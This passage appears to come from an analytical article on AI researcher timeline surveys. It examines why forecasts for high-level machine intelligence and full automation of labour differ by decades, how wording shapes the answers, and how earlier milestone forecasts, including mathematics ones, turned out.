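Some of the most useful tests can be run on the 2023 survey data, which are public, and Adamczewski has released code for analysing them. Each person in the FAOL group gave a date for the occupation they thought would be automated last and a date for FAOL, so the two answers can be compared person by person. If the dates are close together, FAOL is dated late because of what people think about the hardest jobs. If FAOL is typically decades later, something about the phrase itself must be responsible, and adoption becomes a much more likely explanation. A modest difference would be reasonable in either case, because people who aren't sure which occupation will be last should allow for having named the wrong one.

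The milestone tasks offer another test, since each respondent received only four of the 39. If the tasks came before HLMI in the 2023 questionnaire, respondents who happened to get harder ones, such as the mathematics problem, may have given later dates for HLMI. This would mean that examples affect what people understand by "every task". If HLMI came first, as it did in 2022, the choice of tasks could not have affected the HLMI dates.

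In 2022, the HLMI and FAOL questions each ended with optional boxes where respondents could say how they had interpreted the question and what considerations had mattered to them. Remarks about regulation or public acceptance would point to adoption as an explanation for the gap, and remarks about robots would point to physical work. Because only some people fill in such boxes, the comments would be better evidence that some respondents read a question a certain way than of how many did.

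Separating the effect of order from the effect of wording requires an experiment. The team could ask some people about FAOL at the start of the survey, before they have thought about any particular job. If their dates were close to the usual HLMI dates, the earlier questions would be the main cause of the gap. The team could also run the reverse experiment. Before answering about HLMI, people would estimate dates for four tasks and name the last task that machines will master. If searching for a hard case leads people to give later dates, the HLMI dates should move toward the usual FAOL dates. Adding the sentence about scientific disruption to half of the FAOL questions would be an easy way to test whether its absence matters.

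The team could also ask the same people both questions, in random order and with both definitions visible. It could then ask those who still put FAOL decades after HLMI to explain why, and learn whether they were thinking of a different event or disagreed with the argument that HLMI implies FAOL.

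## Does the gap show that expert forecasts are unreliable?

Critics of expert forecasts treat the gap as a failed consistency test. Similar groups of people should give similar dates for the same event. The questions about HLMI and FAOL seem to describe the same event, yet in 2023 the dates were 69 years apart. At least one date must therefore depend more on the question's wording than on a settled belief about the event. Nobody can tell from the answers which one, so the critics conclude that neither is a good guide to when the event will happen.

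This argument assumes that HLMI implies FAOL, which would make it inconsistent to forecast a later date for FAOL. Anyone who thinks a job is much more than its tasks can accept both dates as honest forecasts of different events.

Respondents may also have misread a question, for example by estimating when employers would adopt the machines. In that case, their beliefs could be settled, contrary to what the critics claim, but the published date would still be unreliable because 2116 would be a forecast of a different event from the one the survey defined.

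A large sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, but that works when the errors are in different directions and cancel out. If the word "occupation" pushes most people toward later dates, the average will be later too.

### Who makes the argument

Grace and colleagues make a version of this argument when discussing their survey's limits. They write that large framing effects suggest "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". They cite a more extreme case from another project, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to human survival differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

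Alexander makes the fullest case that the forecasts are unreliable in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People without a firm opinion make one up on the spot, and a small change of wording can change their answer. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about the date of human-level AI in these terms. That fits the survey's finding that few respondents had thought a great deal about the question.

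In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard used the gap to criticize a different survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at prediction. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario was very optimistic about AI and could have raised respondents' expectations. In reply to the defence that the answers showed no sign of this, Bouchard pointed out that nobody could have detected the gap between HLMI and FAOL from the HLMI answers alone. Finding an effect of wording requires comparing answers to at least two wordings.

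This is a good argument for testing the panel's questions, but it doesn't establish that the scenarios biased anyone. A separate mistake involving the same question is better documented. Following up on an objection from Bouchard, titotal showed that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The institute corrected its report, and at least one panelist admitted to misreading the question too.

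The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also cites the gap as an example of a framing effect, but it uses the wrong definition of HLMI. It compares FAOL with machines that match a typical person in most professions, a definition from Müller and Bostrom's older survey. If the HLMI question had used that definition, a large gap would be reasonable, since doing *most* jobs as well as a typical person is far easier than doing *all* of them better and more cheaply. The example supports a framing effect only with the survey's actual definition.

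### What might survive the inconsistency

The survey team varied its wording to reveal this sensitivity. Grace still considers the results worth having as "rough estimates" because guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology is already guessing how it will develop, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but it doesn't help anyone decide between 2047 and 2116, and a policy that makes sense for one date may be a poor choice for the other.

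Changes over time might be more trustworthy than the dates themselves. If asking about occupations multiplies the wait that people would otherwise give by the same factor in each survey, the percentage change between surveys is unaffected. The change from 2022 to 2023 fits this well, since the waits for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor both fell by a little over a third. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for the 32 milestone tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

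Between 2016 and 2022 the two forecasts moved in opposite directions, with the expected wait getting shorter for HLMI and longer for FAOL. The 2016 FAOL date is based on few answers, so this could be noise, but it leaves only one pair of surveys to support the case for a reliable trend.

Answers about extinction varied much less with wording. In 2023 the team asked three different questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%. A fourth question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, also had a median of 5%. Grace concludes that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however the team asks. But stable answers can still be wrong, and none of these questions included examples of very low probabilities, which greatly changed the college graduates' estimates.

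### Which date people use

Most people who cite a date from the survey give only one, so they don't have to address the inconsistency. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that readers mostly see the earlier HLMI date.

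One introductory article used only the HLMI date when it said that experts expected human-level AI within its readers' lifetimes. A reader objected that the survey had also produced a FAOL date of 2116, when most of them would be dead. The article was revised to include that date and the combined forecast, but it still leaned toward HLMI as a measure of human-level AI. The reason given was that if people expect FAOL later because of obstacles other than a lack of general ability, HLMI is closer to what the article was about. The article presented this reading as uncertain, and the caution was justified. The definition of FAOL excludes legal and commercial obstacles, so the explanation works only if respondents ignored the definition.

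Vasco Grilo drew the opposite lesson, presenting the combined forecast, with its 50% date of 2073, as evidence that experts' timelines are longer than people have been told. Grilo also offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. The complaint about selective reporting is fair. But the 2073 date comes from giving FAOL the same weight as HLMI, so it can't be evidence that FAOL deserves that weight.

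Other forecasts give some reason to lean toward the HLMI date over the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues list several that rely on judgment, including 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, and 2039 from the forecasting site Metaculus as of 2023. The latest is 2060, which is still earlier than the FAOL date. However, these forecasts were about "general" or "transformative" AI, and the forecasters had probably seen one another's numbers.

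A newer question from the expert panel is more informative because it refers to both occupations and tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chances are therefore about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

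So the experts put the 50% date decades before 2116, even though the question asked about every occupation of a certain kind. The panel's definition is easier to meet than FAOL because it excludes physical work and allows some failures and higher costs. Views had also changed since 2023, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the wording. But it suggests that mentioning occupations isn't enough on its own to produce a date in the next century.

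### How earlier forecasts turned out

Consistency is only an indirect test of a forecast. A better test is whether the predicted events happened on time, which we can now check for some of the milestone tasks.

About six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023) scored its forecasts for 32 tasks. The forecasts implied that about 9 tasks would have been achieved by then, and by Levermore's count 10 had been. Their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The score got worse when Levermore made every date 1.5 times as far away or brought it closer by the same factor, so respondents as a group were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic.

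The good score is fragile because it depends on disputed verdicts. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of the analysis, readers challenged several of them, including whether AI could already write a good high-school essay. Levermore had said no. Respondents had given the essay a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven, and the scoring method rounded down to 10%. Changing that one verdict to yes would raise the average score by (0.81 − 0.01)/32, or 0.025, bringing it to about 0.24, which is hardly better than the score for answering 50% to every question.

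The 2022 forecasts look worse. Alexander, writing in 2023, found that nine of the 32 tasks had already been achieved, eight of them before their 10% dates. If the forecasts were good, we would expect only about three tasks to be achieved that early. All nine also came before their 50% dates, but that is weaker evidence against the forecasts, because the earliest 50% date was 2024 and no task could yet have been late.

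Some of the nine tasks had already been achieved when the survey went out. Respondents expected that in 2027 a machine would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. They may have assumed that the survey asked only about things that didn't exist yet. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, in the judgment of Alexander's graders. Respondents had expected those tasks to take between four and ten years.

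Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and would give the same number whenever they were asked. If so, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median task's date moved three years later, half as much as this explanation predicts. The HLMI date doesn't fit the explanation, because it barely moved over those six years and then jumped earlier.

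Experts have also underestimated progress more recently. In late 2025, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers. But the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other tests of AI ability.

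### The mathematics forecasts

The most striking comparison comes from mathematics. In 2023 the survey team asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem", in the words of VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar reward. The aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve such problems by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

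On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof came three years after the survey and 24 years before the forecast's 50% date.

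Whether this completes the task depends on how much human help is acceptable. The wording VentureBeat gives doesn't require AI to work alone, but some respondents may have assumed it would. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict reader could therefore judge the task incomplete.

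The survey's other mathematics research task is stricter. It requires machines to routinely and autonomously prove theorems good enough for top journals, and to come up with the theorems themselves. The 2023 forecast for this task was 22 years. The Riemann proof alone doesn't show whether that forecast was right, because solving a famous problem posed by a person doesn't show that AI can choose worthwhile new ones.

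The expert panel's question avoids the difficulty about autonomy because it also counts substantial assistance from AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof meets that description, and it came about a year after the panel's report. The panelists weren't exactly wrong, since the median expert thought this more likely than not. But a quarter of them put the chance at only about 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

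### What the misses imply for the two dates

Early success in mathematics doesn't mean that HLMI and FAOL will come decades early too. Both require machines to succeed at everything, so their dates depend on whatever takes longest. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster in writing and coding than the 2016 respondents expected, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. If physical work is the last obstacle, even many mathematical breakthroughs may not change the dates of HLMI and FAOL much.

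The misses cast more doubt on the FAOL forecasts. Respondents expected computing, science and AI research to be among the last jobs that machines could do. Their late dates therefore seem to have rested largely on the difficulty of intellectual work, where AI has often advanced faster than researchers expected. This is a better reason to think 2116 is too late than HLMI's earlier date is.

It isn't a decisive reason, because mathematical proofs are unusual: a computer can check them line by line, which gives an AI system clear feedback. Much of a researcher's job, by contrast, is deciding what is worth doing when nobody can check the answer. A respondent who had this part of the job in mind in 2023 could still defend a late date for FAOL.

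Accuracy in short-range forecasts also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the year's benchmark scores were mostly close. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. But those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still differ by decades on when machines will be able to do every job, because they disagree about what the tests don't measure.
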